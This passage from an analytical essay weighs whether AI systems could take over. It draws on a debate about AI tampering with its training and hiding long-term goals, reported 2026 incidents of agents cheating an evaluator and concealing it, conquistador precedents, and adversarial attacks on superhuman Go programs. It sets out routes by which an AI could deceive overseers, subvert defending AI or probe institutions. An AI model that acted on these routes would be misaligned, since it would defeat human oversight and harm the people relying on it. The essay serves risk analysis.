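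Choosing between AI systems can have the same effect. If 95 per cent of them have short-term goals and 5 per cent have long-term ones, those with short-term goals will take quick opportunities to cheat and get caught, and the company will keep those with long-term goals. Christiano made what he called a wild guess of a 40 per cent chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques.

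Long-term goals could also survive training without any cheating. Like the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's earlier essay, an AI with such a goal would have a reason to score well in training. Its reason would be to keep the training process from changing that goal. Christiano estimated about a 25 per cent chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would have no simple fix.

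Edelman replied that tampering would hurt the companies that used the AI, much as a dishonest employee does, so they would work hard to prevent it. He thought even a superhuman AI would struggle to hide its tampering almost perfectly, and that deceptive long-term goals would have to arise extremely consistently to defeat the essay's argument. Christiano also expected companies to notice the problem, but he thought more training could often remove the visible symptoms quickly, and that competition would tempt companies to settle for that.

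Events have since supported the beginning of Christiano's story. In the incidents of 2026, OpenAI's agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. But this tampering was short-term, and it doesn't show that correcting such behaviour produces longer-term goals.

Barak and Edelman wanted more work on prevention, such as using AI to help secure software, partly because it also stops human criminals. Christiano agreed that in computer security, defenders might win even against a much more capable attacker. His last worry was that in most fields, people facing AI with superhuman short-term skills would need other AI to contain it, and the defending AI might join the other side.

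He compared the people in charge to laypeople overseeing the senior engineers who build Amazon, when each engineer cares only about looking good that day. The laypeople could ask the engineers to criticise one another's work, but might not be able to tell who was right. Barak replied that an engineer would have to promise something measurable, such as a faster website, which a manager could check without understanding the code.

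The two sides ended up fairly close. Christiano could accept a 75 per cent chance that AI built by current methods would avoid these problems. He considered 90 per cent too high but plausible, and 99 per cent hard to defend. Barak preferred not to put probabilities on such events. Edelman agreed that his and Barak's argument should lower some people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe without ruling it out.

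### When the AI engineers change sides

Even if Barak and Edelman are right that the human chief executive plans as well as the rival AI, the human-led firm still relies on AI engineers to write its software, check its accounts and guard its network. If those engineers secretly work for the rival, the chief executive's judgement is of little use, because it depends on reports that the engineers wrote. The AI-run firm can then win with a strategy that a person could have thought of.

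The objection therefore works well against stories in which AI wins by superior strategy, as Sable does in much of its story. People with equally capable advisers would have a fair chance of noticing Sable's sabotage or guessing the pandemic's purpose. The objection is much weaker against *AI 2027*, where the advisers themselves serve Agent-5 and people rely on AI to watch for trouble.

Even then, some strategy is still needed, because the AI engineers must all favour the rival, or at least not expose those that do. Barak and Edelman's conclusion is therefore much more likely to hold for a firm that uses several unrelated models than for one whose defences are all run by copies of a single model.

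### Longer tasks that people can still check

Barak and Edelman forecast in 2022 that AI would be most useful over a "not-too-long horizon". AI can now finish far longer tasks than it could then. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. It was 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

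Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, it had doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). At the faster rate, agents would go from week-long tasks to tasks that take a person a working year in about 20 months.

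The measurements are rough. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and as of January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay by a METR employee, predicted that agents would pass 100 hours on such software tasks by the end of 2026, but it also questions whether the measure still means much for work that would take a person several weeks.

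Even a year-long task could be short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense if people could check the result. A computer scores every task in METR's original set. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that none of them involves other agents and very few punish mistakes. Success at these tasks is evidence of persistence and technical skill, but only weak evidence of how a model would fare against opponents who adapt.

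Barak and Edelman were too pessimistic about reinforcement learning, which they thought had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. It has since driven large gains in coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Models have improved less at tasks that require judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) included more open-ended tasks for METR's November update. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

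Evidence from inside a real company supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35 per cent. Success depended more on the kind of work than on its length. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Some of the improvement since March may be due to researchers delegating different tasks.

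Naam uses such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real work that AI can do. An agent that succeeds half the time at three-hour jobs looks very different from one that succeeds half the time at week-long jobs. Real jobs are messier than METR's tasks and have less clear goals, and the same is true of any attempt to take power.

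OpenAI in 2026 looks rather like Barak and Edelman's firm with human leaders and AI engineers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents seldom did high-level planning in the first eight months of the year. The researchers who ran the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra said that people came up with all its central ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), they said they developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

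OpenAI's researchers are also supervising much more AI work than before. In October each ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour every day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. The more agents each person directs, the less of their work that person can read, and the more the company has to judge the agents by results. Christiano's story of tampering begins with this reliance on results.

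## Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque: conquest in an unknown land

Barak and Edelman saw little evidence that ingenious long-term strategies work outside games. The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century look like counterexamples, since a few hundred men brought down empires of millions soon after arriving. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, presented these conquests as precedents for an AI takeover in a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. He said he wasn't a historian, called the essay just a blog post and invited corrections.

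He claims that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, knows very little about the place and is divided. It needs an advantage over its enemies in both technology and "diplomatic and strategic cunning", but a small one is enough. An AI might therefore take over without godlike inventions or the ability to talk anyone into anything.

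### Three campaigns

Hernán Cortés landed on the Mexican coast on 21 April 1519 with 450 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, part of a history textbook. The Spanish governor of Cuba had backed the expedition, then tried to stop it. Inland, Cortés fought some peoples and allied with others, above all the Tlaxcalans. They were old enemies of the Mexica, or Aztecs, who ruled much of Mexico from the island city of Tenochtitlan. The emperor, Moctezuma, let Cortés into the city in November. Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him until an uprising drove the Spaniards out in the summer of 1520. They returned with a huge allied army in May 1521, and the city fell that August.

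Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. The empire had suffered a devastating epidemic, and Atahualpa had just won the throne in a war against his brother. Pizarro promised to come in peace, then ambushed Atahualpa's retinue at the town of Cajamarca and seized him. The Inca armies nearby held back, probably out of confusion and fear for their emperor's life. Pizarro gave orders through Atahualpa for months, killed him, and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of Inca generals. Manco Inca, a puppet ruler, later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but couldn't retake the capital. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572.

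In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the harbours that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did. He took Goa, in India, in 1510 and Malacca, on the Malay Peninsula, in 1511. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513, but his attack on Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, failed that year, and he did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515.

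### A method for unfamiliar places

Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains these victories. He imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and leaving. They would have known the country far better than Cortés, but Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered Mexico. He concludes that the conquistadors must also have been better at strategy and diplomacy. They knew when they could break their word and which outrages people would tolerate, while local rulers often misjudged them.

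However, the thought experiment removes other advantages besides cunning. The 500 warriors would have had no immunity to European diseases, no reinforcements from overseas and no distant king to represent, and their neighbours would have known exactly who they were.

Kokotajlo attributes the cunning to experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. The Portuguese had spent about a century sailing down the African coast, taking ports and building forts.

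The historian Matthew Restall goes further in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), arguing that Cortés and Pizarro mostly followed standard procedure, which was to find an interpreter, recruit allies among the ruler's enemies, frighten people with displays of violence and seize the ruler in public. He writes that the two men "were not original in their decisions and actions" (quoted in SuperSummary's study guide to the book).

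Other research supports him on the boldest step, capturing the ruler. *Patterns in Early Spanish Overseas Expansion* (Kicza, 1992) shows that from the Canaries onwards, the Spaniards usually captured the local ruler and governed through him. The chroniclers did not treat the capture of Moctezuma or Atahualpa as a great innovation. Kicza also finds that an expedition's leader had to be a respected veteran of the Americas, while his men had rarely been soldiers. The force at Cajamarca included 19 artisans, 13 merchants and 12 clerks, so a few experienced leaders were apparently enough.

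Restall and Kokotajlo both trace the conquistadors' skill to practice, so they disagree less than they seem to. They differ over how much judgement the conquistadors needed to apply what they had practised in a new country. Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexican politics when he landed, but he had a method for finding out. On the coast, defeated enemies gave him an enslaved woman, Malinche, who spoke Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica, and a Mayan language. One of his men had learned Mayan after a shipwreck, so together they could translate between Nahuatl and Spanish. According to Macmillan, within weeks they had told Cortés about the empire's weaknesses.

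Chollet gives the example of a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen, even a new one, because it knows what kitchens contain and how to search them. The conquistadors similarly expected any kingdom to have a ruler they could seize and subjects who hated him.

Kokotajlo accepts that an AI would presumably have no experience of taking over the world, but suggests that greater intelligence might give it the same advantage. The disagreement is about whether intelligence can replace experience in this way, and the three conquests can't settle it because experienced men led all of them.

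Pedro de Mendoza's expedition is closer to a test of whether experience mattered. Mendoza, a nobleman with no record of conquest in the Americas, sailed from Spain in 1535 with about 1,300 people to colonise the Río de la Plata, in what is now Argentina. Most of them, including Mendoza, died of disease, hunger or attacks within a year, according to Kicza. He failed with nearly eight times as many people as Pizarro, but inexperience may not have been the main reason, because he had no empire to capture.

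### Driven out of Tenochtitlan

The procedure broke down in Mexico in 1520. In May, Cortés left the capital to fight a larger Spanish force that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. He defeated it in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. Meanwhile Pedro de Alvarado, whom he had left in charge of no more than 120 men, massacred Mexica nobles at a religious festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards.

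When Cortés returned, he and his men were soon under siege. They made Moctezuma go onto a roof to speak to the crowd, according to *The Conquest of the Americas (Fifteenth and Sixteenth Centuries)*, an encyclopedia entry. But the Mexica had watched the Spaniards rule through their captive emperor and had already replaced him with his brother Cuitlahuac, which made Moctezuma almost worthless as a hostage. Moctezuma died within days, and the Spaniards fled the city at night with heavy losses.

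Cortés then needed a different plan. He took refuge in Tlaxcala and spent the following months winning over or subduing the cities around the lake. His carpenters built 13 small warships, and thousands of Tlaxcalan porters carried them in pieces over the mountains. The ships let him cut off the island city despite its hundreds of canoes. The Mexica adapted too, driving stakes into the lake bed to trap the ships and fixing captured swords to long poles to use against horses.

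Spaniards were familiar with sieges, ships and alliances, but nobody had combined them against an island capital in the mountains, 2,200 metres above sea level. Cortés did this against opponents who had just beaten him and kept changing their tactics. His siege is the best evidence from the three campaigns that success required skill in a new strategic situation.

It is less clear how much of the skill was Cortés's own. The Tlaxcalans could have killed the survivors, and some of their leaders favoured siding with the Mexica. Reviewers of Restall's later book, *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, disagreed about how it portrays him. Justin Lyons found a Cortés who blunders through a culture he doesn't understand and controls nobody, whereas Kirkus Reviews found a shrewd politician who managed his alliances skilfully.

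Much of the evidence for Cortés's brilliance comes from Cortés himself. *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero* (Restall, 2016) explains that his letters to the king became the main source for a biography by his secretary, and that later writers built on both. These writers often credited him with dividing peoples who were already divided when he arrived. His later career doesn't suggest an unusual gift for unfamiliar places either. In 1524 he marched to Honduras to punish a rebellious captain. He lost many of his soldiers over nearly two years and returned to find other men governing Mexico.

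Cortés also got a second chance. His enemies couldn't reach him easily in Tlaxcala, and newcomers kept arriving from the coast. By May 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards, twice as many as he had landed with, despite the losses of the previous summer. An AI that people discovered and drove off its servers would need a similar refuge to learn from its defeat.

### Allies and smallpox

Kokotajlo puts the army that attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521 at about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. The Spaniards therefore made up at most about 1 per cent of it. He gives the defenders between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the two sides may have been about the same size.

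For this reason, many historians no longer ask how a handful of Spaniards defeated an empire. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, calls the question misleading and reviews books that ask instead why so many groups joined forces. Restall now regrets the phrase "native allies" because local leaders often recruited the Spaniards. The New York Review of Books describes the Spaniards in Restall's account as one small faction, though ultimately the most politically astute, in a Tlaxcalan-led war for control of central Mexico.

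Kokotajlo knows that the allies were crucial and counts winning them as diplomacy. But winning allies takes less skill when people already want help against a hated neighbour than when the diplomat has to create the quarrel. The Spaniards' harder achievement was to end up in power afterwards, when they broke their treaties and subjugated their allies as well.

Restall thinks three things largely explain the conquests: disease, divisions among the local peoples, and steel swords, which mattered far more than the few slow guns. He doesn't list superior Spanish cunning. In a passage reprinted in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), he writes that Cortés and Pizarro would very probably have failed if any one of the three had been missing.

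In the comments on Kokotajlo's essay, several readers also argued that disease was decisive. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached Mexico only in 1520, with the force sent to arrest Cortés, and did its damage in Tenochtitlan after Cortés had fled. Smallpox therefore can't explain how he entered the city, captured the emperor or survived the uprising. It also killed both his allies and his enemies, and the last battle was still ferocious.

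Smallpox killed leaders as well as ordinary people. Cuitlahuac, the emperor who had driven the Spaniards out, died of it within months, so the Mexica lost their most successful commander while Cortés was rebuilding his army. The Spaniards mostly kept their leaders, since many of them had survived smallpox as children. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, setting off the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

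Kokotajlo's main reply is that neither plague nor civil war played any part in Albuquerque's success. This shows that a small force can win important victories without an epidemic. But Albuquerque's goal was more modest, and he had continuing support from Portugal and better ships, which could supply a captured harbour even if its garrison controlled nothing inland. He was also following a more practised routine than Cortés or Pizarro. His campaign is therefore poor evidence that conquerors can succeed by improvising.

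Kokotajlo argues that if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion becomes stronger, because an AI wouldn't need one either. This is right about strategic skill, but the AI would then need other advantages comparable to those the conquistadors got from smallpox, local divisions and swords.

### The expeditions that failed

People looking for precedents for takeover will tend to find conquerors who won, because more books are written about them. Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases to suit his argument. He chose Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be a similar story from about the same time, and then found Albuquerque, whom he had never heard of. He also writes that the conquistadors didn't have many failures for each success.

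Restall, by contrast, says that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. His examples include the first attempts to conquer Yucatán, early campaigns in the mountains of Oaxaca, and a journey into the Amazon led by Pizarro's brother Gonzalo. In 1534 Alvarado, by then a veteran of Mexico and Guatemala, set out for the northern Inca lands with thousands of Guatemalans and 500 Spaniards, three times as many Spaniards as Pizarro had at Cajamarca. Many of the expedition's members froze to death crossing the Andes. Pizarro's partner got there first, and Alvarado sold him most of the force. According to Dyck, most histories of the conquest of Peru mention this expedition only in passing.

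With enough attempts, a few successes need little explanation. To take invented numbers, suppose 40 expeditions set out and each has a 5 per cent chance of a great conquest. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least two great conquests is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ − 40 × 0.05 × 0.95³⁹ ≈ 60 per cent

Two famous victories would then be quite likely, although any particular leader would probably fail.

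But luck doesn't explain the pattern well. The Spaniards conquered the two largest empires in the Americas, as Kokotajlo points out, but Kicza notes that they had little success against the peoples of the deserts, mountains and jungles at the edges of their territory. An empire gave them a ruler to seize, subjects with grievances and a system of tribute they could take over intact. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay observed something similar in Africa and Brazil, where there was often no central government to capture and local people played the Europeans off against one another.

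The Spanish method therefore seems to have worked well on one kind of society and badly on others. A modern country would be vulnerable in the same way if it ran its ministries, police and power stations through a single AI system, because whoever controlled that system could give orders to all of them. Capturing a president would achieve much less, because governments have rules for replacing a president, as the Mexica had for replacing their ruler.

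### What an AI could repeat

The conquerors' alliances offer the closest parallel to an AI takeover. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, rather than between humans and robots. The side with the advisers wins, but by the end its advisers are in charge. The Tlaxcalans had sound reasons to join the Spaniards, and they defeated their old enemy. A government that used AI against a rival might have equally sound reasons. If so, the AI could rely on its human allies for most of the fighting and much of the local knowledge.

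The conquistadors succeeded even though they fought each other. Cortés fought the men sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's followers fought a civil war during the conquest. Rivalry between AI systems might therefore not save humanity, although it would give people chances to turn one system against another.

The defenders' ignorance is a weaker parallel to an AI takeover. Neither the Mexica nor the Incas had met an enemy from across the ocean. Mexico fell 11 years before Pizarro reached Cajamarca, but Atahualpa seems to have known nothing about it and walked into much the same trap as Moctezuma. Governments today would hear of an AI's attack on another country within hours, and they already have years of published warnings. But people have misjudged dangers they had read about, and an AI might choose a method the warnings don't cover.

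Spain could also keep sending men, and its enemies had no way to stop them at the source. An AI's reinforcements would be extra copies of itself, which need chips and electricity that people mostly control. Unless the AI already had its own factories or a government protecting it, its opponents could cut off those supplies, whereas the Mexica could not stop Spain from sending Cortés more men.

One reader asked Kokotajlo why small groups don't conquer countries all the time now, and suggested that powerful states might punish them. Another replied that modern armies need fuel, ammunition and equipment that invaders can't plunder from the countryside. Kokotajlo offered a partial modern example, CIA-backed coups in which a few outsiders with money and good intelligence helped a local faction take power. However, these outsiders had the support of a superpower.

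The conquests also became permanent long after their famous dates. In 1522 the Spaniards were still fortifying Tenochtitlan to hold it, and for centuries most people under Spanish rule went on living in their own communities under their own elders, according to SuperSummary. Spanish control became hard to reverse as settlers kept arriving and repeated epidemics killed most of the Indigenous population. The fall of Tenochtitlan was therefore not yet a takeover by the definition used here.

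## Superhuman Go programs beaten by unfamiliar play

The Mexica drove Cortés out once they stopped reacting as his method required. People might similarly steer an AI into situations it has not practised, even in a field where it is far better than they are. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in Go, a board game in which computers overtook the best human players about a decade ago.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. There are about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no computer can work through them all.

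KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu released in 2019, combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates how promising each move in a position is and who will probably win, and the search uses those estimates to explore possible continuations. The length of the search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. KataGo learned by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusted the network to bring its estimates closer to the search's results and the game's outcome. By 2022 KataGo had played about 57 million of these games, and with more than about 128 visits per move it was stronger than any person.

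### A novice that beats a champion

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from the games. The attacking program searched ahead using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, and each time it was winning often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or one that searched longer. During a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

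A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker exploited this by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo didn't search ahead, and training the attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

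The researchers trained another attacker against the patched program. It found a different weakness after about a million games, using 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's training. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, a setting at which KataGo plays well beyond human strength.

This "cyclic" attack has three stages:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones.
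2. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
3. It cuts off the ring's last means of escape before KataGo defends it, then captures the whole ring and takes a decisive lead.

In one game the team analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent before the tenth move. The attacker started the inner group at move 20 and began to close in on KataGo's ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

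Rings of this kind are very rare in normal games, and KataGo seems to have learned a way of judging groups that fails on them. Changing the colour of one stone to break a ring can change KataGo's evaluation dramatically, even when it makes almost no difference to the real state of the game. Longer searches help, but the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo made 10 million visits a move, which would take over an hour on a powerful home computer. When the researchers allowed KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost, it chose a losing move every time.

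The attacking program is otherwise a poor player. It ranked as a novice after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, and a beginner on the research team beat it.

The attacker's trick sometimes beat programs it hadn't trained against. It won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, which the best human players almost never beat. After studying the attacker's games, Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, won 14 of 15 games without computer help against the strongest program then available on the server. Pelrine won again after giving the program a head start of nine stones. Other people have since used the attack against several more programs.

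### Three defences

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. The old attacker soon won almost no games. But when Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new KataGo, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more practice on such positions would be enough. By May 2024, KataGo had more than twice as much, but a newly trained attacker still won 56 per cent of games against it at 65,536 visits, this time with a larger, oblong ring. Another attacker, which didn't use rings, got the December 2023 version to give away two stones for nothing, in a position where a rule against repetition stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. This worked in 91 per cent of games at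 512 visits, but much less often when KataGo searched further.

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker, trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo rarely lost to attackers from earlier rounds. But the last attacker, trained with only about a quarter as much computing, won 42 per cent of games against it at 65,536 visits.

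The third defence used a different network design. KataGo's network was convolutional, so it processed the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches, and some people suspected that this made it misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It played at about the level of the best humans, but a newly trained attacker won 78 per cent of games against it. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may seldom have reason to build rings, and so may never learn to judge them.

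None of the three defences withstood newly trained attackers, but they did increase the computing needed for an attack. KataGo could also learn to stop any particular attack, and in the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But learning to stop one attack gave KataGo little protection against others, even though the rings in the later attacks look to a person like minor variations on the first and are no harder to defend against.

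### Go and language models since 2024

Later work has reduced the weakness but has not shown that it is gone. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the convolutional and transformer designs in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. This cut the attack's success rate from 70 to 24 per cent on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. But the test used an existing attack, the kind defenders already handle best. KataGo switched to transformers in August 2026 and has now played more than 106 million training games, according to its website. Nobody seems to have published a test of the new networks against freshly trained attackers.

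In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. KataGo surprised Shin in the first game. He said its second move was perhaps a one-point mistake but made a month of preparation useless, according to Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. In the second game Shin chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that settled about a quarter of the board. This left KataGo fewer ways to complicate the game later, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*.

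Shin won the deciding game by concentrating on territory and avoiding fights. But he told The Korea Times (*Humans strike back*, 2026) that he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently, even with a two-stone head start. His victory suggests that a side with a large initial lead may do better by keeping a contest familiar than by trying to surprise its opponent. People would probably have such a lead at the start of a conflict with an AI.

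Language models have a comparable weakness. Scientific American likens the Go attacks to "jailbreaks", prompts that get a chatbot to provide harmful information it was trained to withhold. An attacker may be able to put a model in an unfamiliar situation without understanding its blind spots. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a simple method for models that predict moves in a board game much as a chatbot predicts words. At each turn, the opponent plays the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The paper also describes a more direct attack, in which the opponent plays the legal move most likely to make the model reply with an illegal one.

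### Why a perfect player wouldn't need to adapt

Game theory offers a reason to think that a good enough AI could ignore all this. In 1928 John von Neumann proved a theorem about finite two-player zero-sum games, in which each player has a limited number of strategies and one player's gain is the other's loss. Let A be the table of payoffs to the first player, and let p and q be the probabilities with which the two players choose their strategies. Then

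max_p min_q pᵀAq = min_q max_p pᵀAq = v

The number v is the value of the game. The first player has a "minimax" strategy that earns at least v on average against any opponent, including one who uses a trick nobody has seen before.

In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities a, b and c. Rock then earns c − b on average, paper earns a − c, and scissors earns b − a. Playing each a third of the time earns

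⅓(c − b) + ⅓(a − c) + ⅓(b − a) = 0

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with equal probability will break even on average against a genius without knowing anything about them, but will also only break even against someone who always plays rock. A player who instead chooses rock 40 per cent of the time, and paper and scissors 30 per cent each, can be exploited. An opponent who always plays paper will win 40 per cent of games and lose 30 per cent, gaining an average of 0.1 points a game.

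Go also has a minimax strategy, though nobody knows what it is. Draws were impossible under the rules Wang and colleagues used, so a player who followed that strategy and alternated colours would win at least half its games against any opponent. KataGo won fewer than 3 per cent of its games against the cyclic attacker. It was therefore far from perfect, even though no human could beat it in normal play.

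In theory, some idealised forms of self-play approach a minimax strategy, and researchers have come closer to one in other games than in Go. Wang and colleagues note that programs designed for this have beaten professional poker players and learned Stratego, a game of hidden pieces with far more possible sequences of play than Go. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) found that training against opponents that look for weaknesses made programs harder to exploit in several small games. With enough training of this kind, a Go program might have no weaknesses that anyone could find.

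In a struggle for control of the world, unlike in Go, nobody can list the possible moves. Even a computer game can have moves outside its rules. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of cheating by AI agents, has them play chess or Go against strong programs while the files that run the game can be edited. An agent can win by rewriting a file, which even a perfect Go strategy would not prevent.

An opponent may also take moves away. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary learned which options to remove from a poker program and when. In one simplified form of poker, the program's average result fell from −0.06 to −1.9. People fighting an AI could do something similar by cutting its power or closing its accounts.

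In a game with more than two players, the most a strategy can guarantee may be nothing. Suppose three people divide £100 by majority vote. Any two can agree to share the money and leave the third with nothing, so no strategy guarantees anyone any money. To get some, a player needs an ally and so has to predict what another person will accept. An AI dealing with many governments and companies would face this problem constantly.

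Even where a guarantee exists, it depends on the starting position. An AI with only a few rented servers might lose however well it played, as Stockfish might if it started without its queen.

### Who gets to practise

If an AI's skills have gaps like KataGo's, people might find a tactic that defeats it and use it repeatedly. Pelrine's wins show how little effort this can take once somebody has found the tactic, and it might work on every copy that shares the weakness. Finding the tactic is much harder. KataGo had been public for about three years, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it, before a program discovered the cyclic attack. For roughly nine-tenths of its training steps, that program still struggled whenever KataGo searched ahead. It could keep trying because losing a game did it no harm and KataGo never changed in response.

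People at war with an AI might get only a few attempts, against an opponent that learns from each one. They would have a better chance of finding its weaknesses beforehand. A developer normally keeps a copy of its model and could run it through many simulated conflicts, even after another copy had escaped. The results would be useful only if the simulations were realistic and the escaped copy hadn't changed much. In the story of Sable, the AI designs its own successor, so Galvanic's old copy would have been a poor guide to the successor's weaknesses.

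An AI that lost to a new tactic might also recover quickly, since KataGo needed little training to resist a known attack. But it would have to survive the defeat and still have the computers it needed to retrain. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. Such defences would help an AI that people were attacking, as well as people who use AI to protect themselves.

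People could also be the fixed target. A bank's fraud checks or an army's standing orders may stay the same for years, and an AI could try thousands of approaches against the bank using few resources. The cyclic attacker beat a superhuman Go program while playing like a novice, so an AI might get past a strong institution without being a good general strategist. This would work only if the institution changed slowly and mistook the failed attempts for ordinary crime, as Sable's victims might. An army is less likely than a bank to make that mistake.

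## Language models in games and puzzles they have not seen

KataGo has practised one game, whereas a language model trains on text about almost everything people do, and then on large numbers of tasks in programming, mathematics and office work. If this breadth also teaches a model to handle things it has never practised, breadth and transfer are not entirely separate alternatives. An AI could become good at unfamiliar contests as a side effect of getting better at familiar work, without anyone training it to outwit governments.

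To find out, researchers invent tasks that no model can have met before. The simplest ones have no opponent.

### Puzzles without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test that grew out of Chollet's puzzles, consists of turn-based video games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trying actions and seeing how the picture changes. The games assume only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as what an object is. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, models receive each picture as text and are not told how they are scored. The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people, because a player who understands a game wastes fewer moves than one who tries everything.

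ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, launched it in March 2026 with a technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). People could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. Scores have since risen very quickly, though they depend heavily on how much a model can remember between moves:

| Model (2026) | Standard setup | Model keeps its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March | under 1% | – |
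| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 79% | 97.7% |

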